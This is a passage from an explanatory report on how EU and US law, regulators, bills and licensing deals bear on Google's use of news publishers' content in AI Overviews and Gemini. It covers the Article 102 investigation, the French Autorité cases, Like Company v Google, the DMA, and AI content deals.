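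The answers could decide the case, because Google may argue that the switch has already solved the problem. Stanciuc (2026), in *Brussels is asking publishers whether Google's AI opt-out is any use*, doubts that the switch gives publishers much control. Google declined to comment on the questionnaire and referred Reuters to its June blog post about the switch. When the investigation opened, a Google spokesperson said that the complaint risked stifling innovation in a very competitive market.

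If Google formally committed to keeping the switch, publishers would gain some security even if the switch itself stayed the same. Google can currently withdraw it anywhere outside the UK. The Commission can make a commitment legally binding and fine a company that breaks it, without first proving an abuse.

### Unfair prices and terms under Article 102

The ban on exploitative abuse in Article 102 covers "unfair purchase or selling prices or other unfair trading conditions". The Commission and the courts judge whether a condition is unfair mainly by asking whether the company needs it for a legitimate purpose and whether it goes further than that purpose requires. In 1974 the EU's Court of Justice applied this approach to SABAM, a Belgian society that managed songwriters' copyrights, and said that a dominant society could commit an abuse by demanding more rights from its members than its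 work required.

The Commission has used the rule against technology companies more recently. In March 2024 it fined Apple €1.8 billion for forbidding music apps to tell iPhone users about cheaper subscriptions elsewhere. That November it fined Meta €798 million, partly because Meta's terms for rival classified-ad services that advertised on Facebook let it use their data to benefit its own Marketplace. Publishers make a similar complaint about Google, which collects their pages for search and then uses them in a product that competes for their readers.

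The lack of an agreement between Google and publishers should matter much less under EU law than it did before Judge Mehta, because Article 102 covers what a dominant company does alone. Agreements between companies fall under a separate provision, Article 101. Google could still argue that a "trading condition" requires some trade, and that copying open web pages isn't trade. The advertisers in the Meta case and the app developers in the Apple case had contracts, so those decisions don't fully resolve the question. But Google did attach a condition to a normal search listing until June 2026. EU courts also treat the abuses listed in Article 102 as examples, so the Commission wouldn't need to show that Google's conduct matches one exactly.

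Google's winning argument in Washington could cause it trouble in the European Union. It told Judge Mehta that it had never promised publishers traffic in return for their pages. If traffic isn't payment, Google pays most publishers nothing when it grounds an answer in their articles. To defend this as fair, it would probably have to argue that the visits it sends are valuable compensation, which is close to what Penske argued.

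| Issue | Penske and Chegg in Washington | The Commission's investigation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agreement | The main claim failed without one | Google's own conduct can be enough |
| Right to bring the case | Each company needed antitrust standing | The Commission acts itself, and publishers supply evidence |
| Market | Mehta found "online publishing" too vague | The Commission can rely on dominance in general search, which it first found in 2017 |
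| Separate products | Mehta saw AI Overviews as part of Search | Matters for a tying theory, but not necessarily for unfair terms |
| Unfairness | Not a violation in itself | The Commission has to prove it |

The last row contains the Commission's hardest task, especially if it objects to the price as well as the lack of choice. In 1985, film producers argued before the Court of Justice that French broadcasters paid them too little, but the Court accepted the Commission's view that films vary too much in value for average fees to prove an abuse. Articles vary in value at least as much, and a judge would want to know what a fair price for them is.

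The opt-out switch also makes it harder to argue that publishers have no real choice after June 2026. In the recipe-site example, a site that opted out alone lost only about 2% of its search visits, which Google could cite as proof that publishers are free to opt out. The publishers' reply is that opting out doesn't bring their readers back, but that is an objection more to how Google designs its results page than to the terms on which it takes articles.

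### The press publishers' right and the French cases

France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, has already applied the rule on unfair terms to Google and the press. Its case grew out of the press publishers' right, which the EU created in a 2019 copyright directive. The right gives news publishers control over how online services such as Google copy their publications and make them available to the public (Verfassungsblog, 2025). It doesn't cover links or "very short extracts", and it expires two years after the end of the year of publication.

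When France put the right into national law in 2019, Google told French publishers that it would show extracts and thumbnails of their articles only if they let it do so for free. Most agreed, because a bare link attracts fewer clicks. In April 2020 the Autorité found that Google had probably abused its dominant position by imposing unfair terms, and ordered it to negotiate. Google had used the threat of a worse search listing to get content for free, which publishers say it also did with AI Overviews. The parallel is limited because the French publishers had expressly given permission and the Autorité's decision was interim.

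France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, fined Google €500 million in July 2021 for not negotiating with publishers in good faith. In June 2022 Google made binding commitments to negotiate with publishers and give them the information they needed to value their content. The Autorité fined it another €250 million in March 2024 for breaking several of these commitments. One breach concerned Bard, now called Gemini. Google had trained the model behind it on publishers' content without telling them, and until Google introduced Google-Extended in September 2023, publishers could not refuse this use without affecting how their articles appeared in its other services. Google agreed not to contest the facts but called the fine disproportionate.

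The Autorité punished Google for hiding a use of publishers' content that they should have been able to raise in negotiations. Its decision is therefore useful to a publisher seeking information and bargaining power. It doesn't establish that Google owes anyone money for an AI answer, because the Autorité did not decide whether AI training or AI answers fall under the press publishers' right.

In August 2026 the French newspaper association Apig asked France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, to make Google "respect the commitments made in 2022", according to Euronews' *Google AI summaries* (2026). *French media ask the competition watchdog to make Google pay* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Apig wants payment for AI Overviews. This may be the quickest route to payment in Europe, because the Autorité could enforce promises Google has already made without having to prove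 an abuse from scratch. But the commitments last five years and expire in mid-2027 unless renewed. Google can also argue that a reworded summary doesn't use the protected content it promised to negotiate over.

### *Like Company v. Google*

A case before the Court of Justice should help settle that argument. The plaintiff, Like Company, runs Hungarian websites, including a free, ad-funded one about Lake Balaton. It sued Google Ireland in Budapest, alleging that Google's chatbot had infringed its press publishers' right between June 2023 and May 2024. The Hungarian court asked the Court of Justice whether the right covers training a model on news articles and giving users answers based on them.

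Like Company's main example concerns an article about a singer called Kozsó, who wanted to bring dolphins to the lake. When asked to summarise it, Gemini described a 25-metre pool and said critics feared for the animals, but the article contained neither detail (Rijo (2026), in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*).

According to Stephenson Harwood's *CJEU to rule on AI and copyright in a landmark case*, Google argues that Gemini doesn't reach a "new public", because the articles were already open to everyone, and that any resemblance to them is incidental or the result of hallucination. Google also relies on EU exceptions for temporary copies and for text and data mining. The hearing was held on 10 March 2026, before the court's Grand Chamber according to Google's law firm, Hengeler Mueller. A judge asked about the risk that a model memorises text. Google's lawyer accepted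 that nobody can completely rule this out, but said there was no evidence that it had happened with these articles, Hong reported for Courthouse News.

On 3 November Advocate General Maciej Szpunar gave his opinion. An advocate general gives the judges independent advice, which they don't have to follow. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) notes that this was the first time generative AI had come before the court.

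The Advocate General advised the judges not to answer the questions about training. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026) explains that there was no evidence that Google had trained Gemini on Like Company's articles, and that he didn't regard training as an "online use" of a press publication. But he added that the exception for text and data mining generally permits training.

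Under that exception, anyone with lawful access to a work may copy it for analysis by computer, unless the owner has opted out. For material on the web, the opt-out must be machine-readable, for example in robots.txt. A European publisher can therefore refuse training in advance, whereas an American publisher depends on how a judge weighs fair use afterwards. Opting out does little for articles that Google has already copied. The exception also may not cover everything that training produces. In November 2025 a Munich court ruled against OpenAI because its models had memorised song lyrics and could repeat them, which the court held went beyond data mining.

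Szpunar treated grounding as an online use, so the press publishers' right can apply to it. He would find an infringement in two situations, as Rijo summarises them:

- Google reaches the article by getting around a paywall or a technical block on bots.
- The answer recognisably reuses the article's way of telling the story, so that the user no longer needs to read the original.

He stressed that publishers have no monopoly over the news, so a chatbot may repeat the facts in an article. But paraphrasing is not a complete defence. He also rejected Google's argument that publishers who leave their sites open have implicitly agreed to this use. Google would be responsible for infringing answers if they were inherent in its business model or if it hadn't taken credible and effective steps to prevent them.

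Like Company's own example probably fails this test, because a chatbot that invents a pool and its measurements is not closely following an article that mentions no pool. Oddly, a badly inaccurate summary may therefore be safer for Google under this right than an accurate one.

The case is about the Gemini chatbot, but Google grounds AI Overviews in much the same way. Publishers normally admit Googlebot, sometimes even behind their paywalls, so the situation involving a paywall or block will seldom arise in search. The test for answers is closer to the one for "substitutive summaries" in the Cohere case, and overviews built from several pages would be just as hard to challenge.

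Publishers suing in the EU would still have some advantages over plaintiffs in the US. Like Company didn't claim to own the copyright in its articles and didn't need to register them. But the press publishers' right belongs only to publishers established in an EU country, and it covers journalism. Penske could use it only through a European company that publishes its titles, and Chegg's homework answers would be unlikely to qualify.

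Legal scholars disagree about how far the court should go. In the Google-funded *Preserving balance in the EU digital single market*, Bonadio and Guadamuz (2026) argue that summaries fall outside the right if they paraphrase an article within very short extracts. The European Copyright Society, a group of academics, accepts that the publisher's complaint is plausible but urges caution because the facts are unclear. In *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, Schrepel (2026) criticises Szpunar's economics. He counts 34 assumptions about the market in the opinion, 18 of them unsourced. He says that the most important is that publishers can bargain with Google, and that no competition authority has found this to be true.

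That criticism matters because a legal right does little for a publisher that has to give it away to stay visible, as the French publishers did in 2019. National laws may help. In an earlier case, which Meta brought over Italy's rules on paying publishers, Szpunar advised that countries have some freedom to make the right effective. SCL's *Advocate General delivers Opinion on fair compensation* mentions a duty on platforms to negotiate as one such measure.

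The judges had not ruled by early December 2026. Hong expected a judgment several months after the opinion, which would probably be in 2027. The Hungarian court would then apply the judgment to Like Company's evidence, and courts in other EU countries would have to follow the same interpretation.

### The Digital Markets Act

The Commission can also act under the Digital Markets Act, a 2022 law that imposes fixed duties on the largest platforms. Under this law, the Commission doesn't have to define a market or prove harm to competition in each case. Google has had to follow these duties in running its search engine since March 2024.

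The Digital Markets Act prohibits Google from ranking its own services above similar ones from other companies. On 23 July 2026 the Commission found that Google had broken this rule by favouring its own shopping, flight, train, hotel, map, translation, sports and gaming services (European Commission, *Case DMA.100193*, 2026). It fined Google €460 million, or 0.13% of Alphabet's turnover, and ordered it to stop. The finding does not cover AI Overviews (Rijo, *Google faces cease-and-desist orders on nine services in EU search decision*, 2026).

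Publishers could ask the Commission to extend the same reasoning to AI Overviews, which take the best position on the page. They would first have to show that AI Overviews are a service distinct from Google Search. Mehta rejected a similar argument in Washington, but his view doesn't bind the Commission. The Commission has now treated sports results and translations as distinct services even though Google shows them on its results page, and an AI answer that can replace a news article is not obviously more a part of search than they are.

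Google must also give businesses fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory access to its search engine. The Commission relied on this duty in November 2025, when it opened an investigation into how Google ranks publishers. Google's "site reputation abuse" policy targets pages that outside companies place on a well-known site to benefit from its ranking, such as a coupon section on a newspaper's website. The Commission said that Google was demoting news publishers for carrying content from commercial partners, which is a normal way for them to earn money.

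Google gave way within ten months. Since 30 August 2026 it has not applied these demotions to searches by users in the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein). The Commission welcomed the change and said it would monitor the new policy, according to Reuters' *Google changes spam policy in EU to avert antitrust fine* (2026). The change may help publishers less than it appears to. Rijo (2026), in *Google drops EEA search penalties under site reputation policy August 30*, explains that Google may now rank such a section separately from the rest of the site. A coupon page that no longer benefits from the newspaper's reputation could rank about as low as before. Google complained that applying the Digital Markets Act too broadly could stop it from dealing with real threats to its search results.

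The investigation did not concern AI, but its legal basis might suit publishers better than the rule on favouring Google's own services. If Google made consent to AI answers a condition of normal access to search, the Commission could examine whether that condition was fair without deciding whether AI Overviews are a separate service. The Commission has not announced such a case, and Google would probably respond by pointing to the opt-out switch.

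### Complaints under the Digital Services Act

Publishers in Germany and Italy have complained under a different law, the Digital Services Act, which covers illegal content, transparency and risks to society. In September 2025 an alliance of German media and civil society groups complained about AI Overviews to the Federal Network Agency, which enforces the Act in Germany. A month later the Italian newspaper publishers' federation, FIEG, complained to the communications regulator AGCOM and called the feature a "traffic killer". Both groups argued that AI Overviews threaten the variety of news people see and publishers' income.

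The argument has some basis in the Act, because very large search engines have to assess and reduce the risks they create for media pluralism. But neither the German nor the Italian regulator can decide it alone, because the Commission supervises those extra duties and Ireland's regulator handles most of Google's other duties under the Act, since Google's EU headquarters is in Dublin. It is unclear how far the German and Italian regulators have taken the complaints.

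Even a fully successful complaint would not bring publishers licence fees. Under the Act, the Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover and make it change its systems. Those changes might include more prominent links or better accuracy checks.

### How long the cases take and what they could pay

The Commission has no deadline for finishing an antitrust investigation. Its earlier cases against Google took three to seven years to reach a decision, but cases under the Digital Markets Act have moved faster.

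| Case | Opened | Outcome | Time taken |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google Shopping (Article 102) | November 2010 | €2.42 billion fine, June 2017 | 6 years 7 months |
| Android (Article 102) | April 2015 | €4.34 billion fine, July 2018 | 3 years 3 months |
| Advertising technology (Article 102) | June 2021 | €2.95 billion fine, September 2025 | 4 years 2 months |
| Favouring its own services (Digital Markets Act) | March 2024 | €460 million fine, July 2026 | 2 years 4 months |
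| Ranking of publishers (Digital Markets Act) | November 2025 | Google changed its policy, August 2026 | 9 months |

The Commission would decide the AI search case in March 2029 if it moved at the pace of the Android case, or in early 2030 at the pace of the advertising case, in which the European Publishers Council was also a complainant (European Commission's *Case AT.40670* (2025)). Commitments from Google could end the investigation much sooner.

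Appeals add years. The EU's General Court didn't rule on Google's appeal in the Android case until September 2022, when it cut the fine to €4.125 billion, and Google then appealed again, according to Mondaq's *Google Android Case C-738/22 P*. In June 2025 an advocate general was still advising the Court of Justice on that second appeal (Digital Policy Alert's *Advocate General issued an opinion recommending dismissal of Google’s appeal*). A company normally has to obey the Commission's order while it appeals, so AI Overviews might change before the appeals ended.

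The Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for breaching Article 102, or about €35 billion for Alphabet. Its fines against Google have never come close to that limit. Any fine would go to the EU budget. The Commission can also order Google to change its conduct, for instance by offering publishers better controls or negotiating with them over payment.

Publishers seeking compensation would have to sue in national courts. If the Commission had already found an abuse, those courts would have to accept the finding, and a publisher would need to prove only that the abuse had cost it money and how much. EU law gives claimants at least five years to sue and pauses that period during an investigation, so publishers can wait for the Commission's decision without losing their claims.

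Such a claim can be worth a lot but take many years, as the Google Shopping case shows. In November 2025, 15 years after the Commission opened its investigation, a Berlin court ordered Google to pay about €465 million to Idealo, a price comparison site controlled by the German publisher Axel Springer. Google said it would appeal. A small news site that is losing readers now probably can't wait that long. Unlike Idealo, it would also have to separate the effect of an unlawful condition from the effect of AI answers that Google could lawfully have shown anyway.

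## US agencies and Congress

American publishers first asked federal agencies to act against AI Overviews in May 2024, the month Google launched them across the US. Since then, no agency appears to have publicly opened an investigation or case about them. Several bills in Congress would give publishers more control over AI companies' use of their work, but none appears to have become law by early December 2026.

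### Requests to the agencies

The News/Media Alliance, a trade association for newspapers, magazines and digital publishers, wrote to the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) at least three times in 2024. Only its May letter was mainly about AI Overviews, and its December petition was about Google's spam policy.

The Alliance sent the first letter in April, after Google removed links to California news sites for some users in response to a state bill that would have made the company pay for news. Adweek reports that the Alliance asked for an investigation under the Sherman Act, the FTC Act and the Lanham Act, which covers trademarks and false advertising.

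On 28 May the News/Media Alliance (2024) asked both agencies to stop Google from expanding AI Overviews. It cited a forecast that Google's AI products would cut some sites' traffic by 64%. That figure looks much too high for the web as a whole, since Agarwal and Sen's experiment implies that outbound clicks from search fall by roughly 15%.

The letter's strongest point was about a commitment Google had made to the FTC. In 2012 the FTC investigated claims that Google had copied content from competing websites and threatened to remove them from search when they objected. It closed the case in January 2013 without suing, but three of its five commissioners said the evidence supported strong concerns, and Google agreed to stop. For five years, websites had something like an opt-out switch, which let them keep their content out of some of Google's specialised services, such as local and shopping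 results, without losing their place in ordinary search.

In September 2024, eight Democratic senators asked for an investigation into whether AI summaries violate antitrust law, according to Gizmodo's *Senators Believe AI Summaries May Be an Antitrust Violation*. The law firm Mintz (2024) quotes their objection that publishers could avoid the summaries only by leaving search completely.

In the December petition, the News/Media Alliance (2024) complained about Google's "site reputation abuse" policy. One publisher had hired more than 30 reporters to comply with the policy, and Google still penalised three of its sites. The petition seems to have had no effect in the US, where the policy still applies.

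In late 2025 Foxglove, the Independent Publishers Alliance and the Movement for an Open Web, which had already complained in London and Brussels, wrote to the Justice Department. Digiday's *From lawsuits to lobbying* (2025) reports that some of their publishers had lost up to 90% of their traffic. The groups also objected that Search Console didn't report visits from AI features separately. Google has since added that data and an opt-out, more likely because of the UK order than the letter.

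Agencies often keep investigations confidential, so one could be under way without publishers knowing. Little is public about publishers' approaches to state attorneys general. States have contributed mainly as co-plaintiffs in the federal search case.

### What an agency can do that a publisher can't

A government agency doesn't need the antitrust standing that Helena and Emmerich lacked in the search market. The Justice Department can sue to stop a violation even if it has lost nothing itself. It can also demand internal documents and testimony before filing a complaint, which Penske could not do.

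The Department would still have to prove a violation of the Sherman Act. Mehta's view that AI Overviews are part of Search would be as much of a problem for a government tying claim as it was for Penske's.

The FTC could also act under Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits "unfair methods of competition". The Supreme Court has held that this covers more than the Sherman Act does. Under Section 5, the FTC could challenge the condition Google attached to a normal search listing without proving that Google had agreed to supply traffic.

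Courts have limited that power, though. In 1980 a federal appeals court in New York overturned an FTC order against the dominant publisher of airline schedules, which had given small commuter airlines worse listings than large ones. The court thought the FTC had gone too far because the publisher didn't compete with the airlines. Google does compete with publishers for readers, so the FTC could argue that the ruling doesn't apply. But in 1984 the same court held that the FTC needs evidence of oppressive conduct when companies have made no agreement, such as an anticompetitive purpose or the lack of a legitimate business reason. Google would answer that it introduced AI Overviews to improve its search engine.

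An agency case would also be unlikely to bring publishers money directly. The FTC mainly wins orders about future conduct, and nobody else can sue under Section 5. State attorneys general can seek triple damages under federal antitrust law, but only for individual residents, not publishing companies.

Singh argues that the agencies are better equipped than publishers to bring a new kind of monopoly claim on this scale. Singh is right about evidence and standing, but a government case would be slow. The Justice Department sued Google over search in October 2020, and the appeal is still pending.

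### The opt-out proposal in the search case

The Justice Department did take up part of the publishers' request. In November 2024 it joined state attorneys general in proposing remedies for Google's search monopoly (Colorado Attorney General's *States, Justice Department seek changes to Google business practices* (2024)). Two of the remedies they eventually put to Mehta concerned publishers:

- **Content deals.** Google could not sign exclusive agreements with publishers or stop them from offering a rival better terms.
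- **Opt-outs.** Publishers could refuse the use of their pages product by product, for example by allowing search indexing but not model training.

Google objected that the opt-out would be difficult to implement. The Department of Justice (2025) replied that Google would not have to remove pages from existing models. Reid, Google's head of Search, had testified that leaving a page out of a model "starting today" would be fine. An internal Google document also described letting publishers appear in traditional results but not in AI Overviews. In a brief supporting neither side, the News/Media Alliance (2025) stressed that Google was using Alliance members' work to ground AI answers.

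Mehta rejected both remedies on 2 September 2025. He found no evidence that Google had signed an exclusive content deal with any publisher. An OpenAI executive had testified that Google could pay publishers a lot more than its rivals, but did not identify an exclusive agreement.

Judge Mehta accepted that publishers were "between a rock and a hard place", but he refused the opt-out. One of the two reasons he gave in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's opinion was that no publisher had testified. An unnamed media executive called this a "cop out" in an interview with Digiday, though choosing the witnesses was the government's job.

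His other reason is harder to overcome with new evidence of lost traffic. Google had broken the law through its contracts with phone makers, carriers and browser companies, so a rule about its treatment of websites did not "fit the wrong". The government has not included the opt-out in its appeal. The Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026) asks instead for a ban on Google's payments for default placement.

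A new case about publishers would therefore need a willing agency, and the Justice Department's priorities are uncertain. Gail Slater, its antitrust chief and the first lawyer listed on the 2025 filing, lost her job in February 2026. Senators questioned what her departure meant for the Google cases (Senator Klobuchar's office (2026)). In April, Democrats asked the Department's watchdog to examine seven antitrust cases in which companies got better outcomes after hiring advisers close to the administration, according to Bloomberg Government's *Democrats Pressure DOJ Watchdog to Probe Antitrust Cases* (2026). But the Department is still defending its win in the Google search case and seeking tougher remedies.

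### Bills in Congress

More than 300 publishing executives planned to lobby in Washington for a bill against AI scraping (Guaglione's *Condé Nast, Hearst among 300 media execs to push federal ‘bad bots’* (2026)). Senators Roger Wicker, a Republican, and Ben Ray Luján, a Democrat, later introduced the Stealth Bot Prohibition Act (Editor and Publisher's *Over 130 news, content and tech organizations back AI bot transparency bill* (2026)). They did so on 18 November, and 131 organisations signed a letter supporting the bill (News/Media Alliance's *Over 130 News, Content, and Tech Organizations Back AI Bot Transparency Bill* (2026)).

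Other bills would require consent or disclosure.

| Bill | Main sponsors | What it would do | Introduced in this Congress |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stealth Bot Prohibition Act | Wicker, Luján | Make AI bots more transparent | November 2026 |
| COPIED Act | Cantwell, Blackburn, Heinrich | Require consent to use works carrying provenance data (a digital record of their origin) for AI | April 2025 |
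| AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act | Hawley, Blumenthal | Let people sue if a company uses their copyrighted work or personal data for AI without consent | July 2025 |
| TRAIN Act | Welch | Let copyright owners subpoena training records | July 2025 |
| CLEAR Act | Schiff, Curtis | Make developers tell the Copyright Office which copyrighted works they trained on | February 2026 |

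Unless Congress passes them first, all five bills will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. The Stealth Bot Prohibition Act was introduced less than seven weeks before that date.

A law against disguised bots would probably do little about AI Overviews, because Googlebot identifies itself and publishers let it in. It could help publishers by making it harder for other AI companies to take articles without a licence. The disclosure bills would help a publisher prove that Google had trained on its work, but most publishers already know that Google reads their pages for grounding.

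The consent bills come closer to addressing the publishers' main complaint. Their value would depend on whether Google could make consent a condition of an ordinary search listing. If it could, most publishers would probably consent, for the same reason they kept letting Googlebot crawl their sites.

None of the five would let publishers bargain together. The Journalism Competition and Preservation Act, sponsored by Senators Amy Klobuchar and John Kennedy, would have given them a temporary exemption from antitrust law to do so. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved versions of it in 2022 and 2023, but the full Senate never voted on either, and the bill doesn't seem to have advanced since.

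### State laws

California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data, including whether it contains copyrighted material, but doesn't require consent or payment. Another California bill, AB 412, would have made developers answer copyright owners who asked whether a model had used their work, but it stalled in the state Senate in 2025. An Oregon bill that would have made large platforms pay for news failed the same year.

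States also have limited room to act. The federal Copyright Act can displace a state law that in effect charges for copying, just as it can displace Penske's unjust enrichment claim. Congress may restrict states further. In September 2026, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The final wording would determine whether California's disclosure rule survives.

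### Laws that make platforms pay for news

Helena and Emmerich overstated Google's response to payment proposals in Spain, Australia, Canada and California when they alleged, as PPC Land reports, that the company blocked news entirely.

| Place | Proposal or law | Google's response | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spain, 2014 | A compulsory fee for news extracts | Closed Google News but kept news in Search | Google News returned in 2022, after Spain let publishers negotiate individually |
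| Australia, 2021 | Bargaining, with arbitration if talks failed | Hid some news from about 1% of users and threatened to withdraw Search | Google and Meta signed deals worth an estimated A$200–250 million a year |
| Canada, 2023 | Compulsory bargaining over news links | Hid news from under 4% of users and threatened to remove it for everyone | Google agreed to pay C$100 million a year |
| California, 2024 | Payment for news | Removed links for some users | The state dropped the bill in exchange for a joint fund |

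These laws and proposals produced money, at least outside Spain. Dudley says they are working in Canada and Australia, and Bagley, Helena's publisher, thinks Congress should have acted long ago. Google has little reason to negotiate with a single publisher whose site it can replace, but a law can solve that problem.

But the payments depend on whether companies are willing to keep carrying news. Meta blocked news on Facebook and Instagram in Canada rather than pay, and in 2024 it said it would not renew its Australian deals. California cut its first contribution to the fund from $30 million to $10 million in 2025. Critics argue that charging for links undermines the open web and that large publishers collect most of the money.

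Google's threat to withdraw is credible. In a test that ended in early 2025, it hid European publishers' news from 1% of users in eight EU countries and reported no change in its Search ad revenue. Google ran the test itself, for only a couple of months, so the result is weak evidence of whether people would eventually change search engines. Publishers have more to lose. Economists who studied the closure of Google News in Spain found that its users visited other news sites about 10% less, and that small publishers suffered most.

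AI answers complicate these laws, because a charge for links gives Google a reason to show fewer of them. If Congress wants to address AI Overviews, it would do better to require payment for using articles to generate answers. It would then have to decide whether to charge for facts, which copyright doesn't protect.

### The administration's position on copyright

The Trump administration opposes making AI companies pay for training data. In its March 2026 recommendations to Congress, the White House said it considers training on copyrighted works lawful but that courts should decide the question. The Justice Department sided with OpenAI on training in September. A bill requiring payment for training would therefore risk a veto.

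The White House was more open to collective bargaining. It suggested that Congress consider letting copyright owners negotiate jointly with AI companies without breaking antitrust law, as long as the legislation didn't decide when a licence is required. This would be much weaker than the Australian or Canadian model because Google could refuse to pay. But if the exemption also covered joint refusals to supply content, publishers could use Google's opt-out switch together, which competition law might otherwise prevent.

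## Licensing deals with Google and its rivals

No US law requires Google to pay for news, so an American publisher that doesn't sue can get money only if Google agrees to a deal. Other AI companies have been buying rights to articles since 2023, in a few cases for tens of millions of dollars a year. Google has paid news publishers for longer, but mostly for uses that Penske didn't complain about.

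### Deals with other AI companies

OpenAI signed the first major deals, with the Associated Press (AP) in July 2023 and the German publisher Axel Springer that December. Prices have varied widely. In 2024 OpenAI was reportedly offering news organisations $1 million to $5 million a year. But its deal with News Corp, the owner of *The Wall Street Journal*, was reportedly worth more than $250 million over five years, according to Press Gazette's *Who's suing AI and who's signing latest* (2026). Part of that sum was reportedly credit for using OpenAI's technology. The British magazine publisher Future said its OpenAI deal was "not financially material".

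| Buyer | Some of the publishers | Main uses | Reported price |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | AP, Axel Springer, News Corp, *The Guardian*, *The Washington Post* | Training in some deals; summaries, quotes and links in ChatGPT | News Corp: over $250 million in five years |
| Microsoft | Axel Springer, Reuters, People Inc. | Answers in its Copilot assistant | People Inc.: a fee per use |
| Amazon | *The New York Times*, Condé Nast, Hearst, Reach | Training and Alexa answers (*Times*); shopping advice (Condé Nast, Hearst) | *Times*: $20–25 million a year; Reach: a fee per use |
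| Meta | Reuters, CNN, Fox News, People Inc., News Corp | Current information for its assistant; News Corp's archive | News Corp: up to $50 million a year |
| Perplexity | *Time*, *Le Monde*, Gannett, *The Independent* | Grounding and display | A share of advertising revenue in many deals |
| ProRata | More than 500 publications | Answers in its search engine, Gist | Half the revenue from answers that use the content |

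The *Times* deal covers training and the display of summaries and short excerpts. *Le Monde*'s deal with Perplexity excludes training. Other announcements leave the uses vague. Davies (2026) writes in *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta* that Meta's December 2025 deals were meant to bring articles into Llama, its language model, while Meta emphasised up-to-date answers with links.

Even the large payments are a small part of a big publisher's income. Amazon's fee is a little under 1% of the *Times*'s 2024 revenue. People Inc. reported $52.7 million in "licensing and other" revenue for the third quarter of 2026 and named Meta and Apple News as significant contributors, but that total includes much more than AI.

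More companies started paying in late 2026. In November, Anthropic made its first paid deal with a news publisher, the AP, after relying on fair use while its rivals paid (Ehsan, 2026, *Anthropic Just Paid a News Publisher for the First Time*). Apple offered partnerships to more than 20 news organisations for its Siri assistant, on terms it has not disclosed (Editor and Publisher, *Apple strikes AI deals with national, international and local news publishers*). Davies reports that Condé Nast has also signed with Meta. David Buttle, a consultant to publishers, told her that product and lifestyle journalism could support Meta's shopping features. Penske's shopping guides might appeal to AI companies for the same reason.

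### Flat fees, fees per use and revenue shares

People Inc.'s innovation chief described its Meta deal as "all-you-can-eat", meaning that Meta pays the same however much it uses. Amazon pays Reach, which owns the *Mirror* and the *Express*, according to use. ProRata shares revenue based on an algorithm's estimate of how much each source contributed to an answer.

Suppose an AI company uses a publisher's articles in 100 million answers a year. Under the first contract, it pays the publisher a flat $1 million. Under the second, it pays one cent per answer. Under the third, it gives half its revenue from each answer to the sources, and this publisher supplies half of the source material, so the publisher gets one cent if an answer earns four.

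| What happens | Flat fee | Fee per use | Revenue share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 million answers earn 4 cents each | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Use doubles | $1 million | $2 million | $2 million |
| The company switches mostly to other sources, and use falls by 90% | $1 million | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Use stays the same, but an answer earns only 1 cent | $1 million | $1 million | $250,000 |
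| The answers earn nothing | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |

A flat fee protects the publisher until the contract ends, when the AI company can use what it has learned about the articles' value to bargain harder. A fee per use pays the publisher more if its work becomes more popular, but the AI company usually counts the uses. Reach's chief executive, Piers North, said its contract gave Reach "more visibility" into how Amazon uses its content. A revenue share also makes the publisher depend on how well the AI company sells advertising or subscriptions.

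All three models can earn very little money for a small paper. If an AI company used a *Helena World* article once for each of the site's roughly 1,530 monthly visitors, a fee of one cent per use would bring in about $184 a year.

### Google's earlier news payments

Google launched News Showcase in 2020 and committed $1 billion to it. The programme pays publishers to choose articles for display in Google News and Discover and to let readers open some paywalled stories for free. Google says more than 2,300 publications in 22 countries were taking part by June 2023. According to Press Gazette, the programme is widely seen as a goodwill or lobbying measure, since the payments bought Google fairly little that it needed.

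In Europe, Google also pays for previews longer than the "very short extracts" exempt from the press publishers' right. Publishers can sign up in Search Console and receive monthly payments, according to Google's *The Extended News Previews Program*.

Google's first news deal for the Gemini app came in January 2025, when the AP agreed to supply a feed of current information. Later that year Google approached some 20 national news organisations about an AI project (MediaPost's *Google Seeks News Publishers For AI Initiative*). In December it announced the News AI pilot, whose first partners included *The Guardian*, *Der Spiegel*, *El País* and *The Washington Post*. Google was testing AI-written article overviews and audio briefings on the partners' Google News pages. It said it was paying for "extended display rights and content delivery methods like APIs", which are direct data feeds (Press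 Gazette).

Under these deals, Google pays for API access, which gives it the text in a convenient form, sometimes within seconds of publication, and for display rights, which let it show more than it otherwise would. It can pay for both and still maintain that it owes nothing for ordinary grounding in AI Overviews, which uses pages Googlebot collects from the open web.

By June 2026 Google was asking its partners for more, including broad rights that could cover training its models, according to PYMNTS's *Google Tells News Publishers to Share Content for AI Training*, which relays a report by The Information on the pilot. Publishers that refuse will eventually lose their annual Google News fee, because Google plans to end that programme. A company can normally stop a voluntary payment, and this threat doesn't involve search rankings. But a local paper that has budgeted for the fee may find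 it hard to refuse. Over 90% of the nearly 600 publishers in the programme's early days were local, regional or community newspapers, according to Google's *Some first numbers on how News Showcase is working*.

A dispute in Belgium shows how hard it is to tell what Google is paying for. Cochez (2026) reported in *Mediahuis ontving via geheime deal 40 miljoen euro van Google* that an internal document described a €40 million Google deal with the newspaper group Mediahuis as compensation for copyright breaches by AI bots. Mediahuis says the money covers only News Showcase. Cochez rejects that explanation in a follow-up, *Mediahuis doet waarheid over deal met Google geweld aan*, because it conflicts with the document. If the document is right, Google has paid over a use it usually treats as free. But one side's internal description doesn't establish what the contract covers, and Google may have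 agreed to pay without accepting that it infringed copyright.

### The AI contribution pilot

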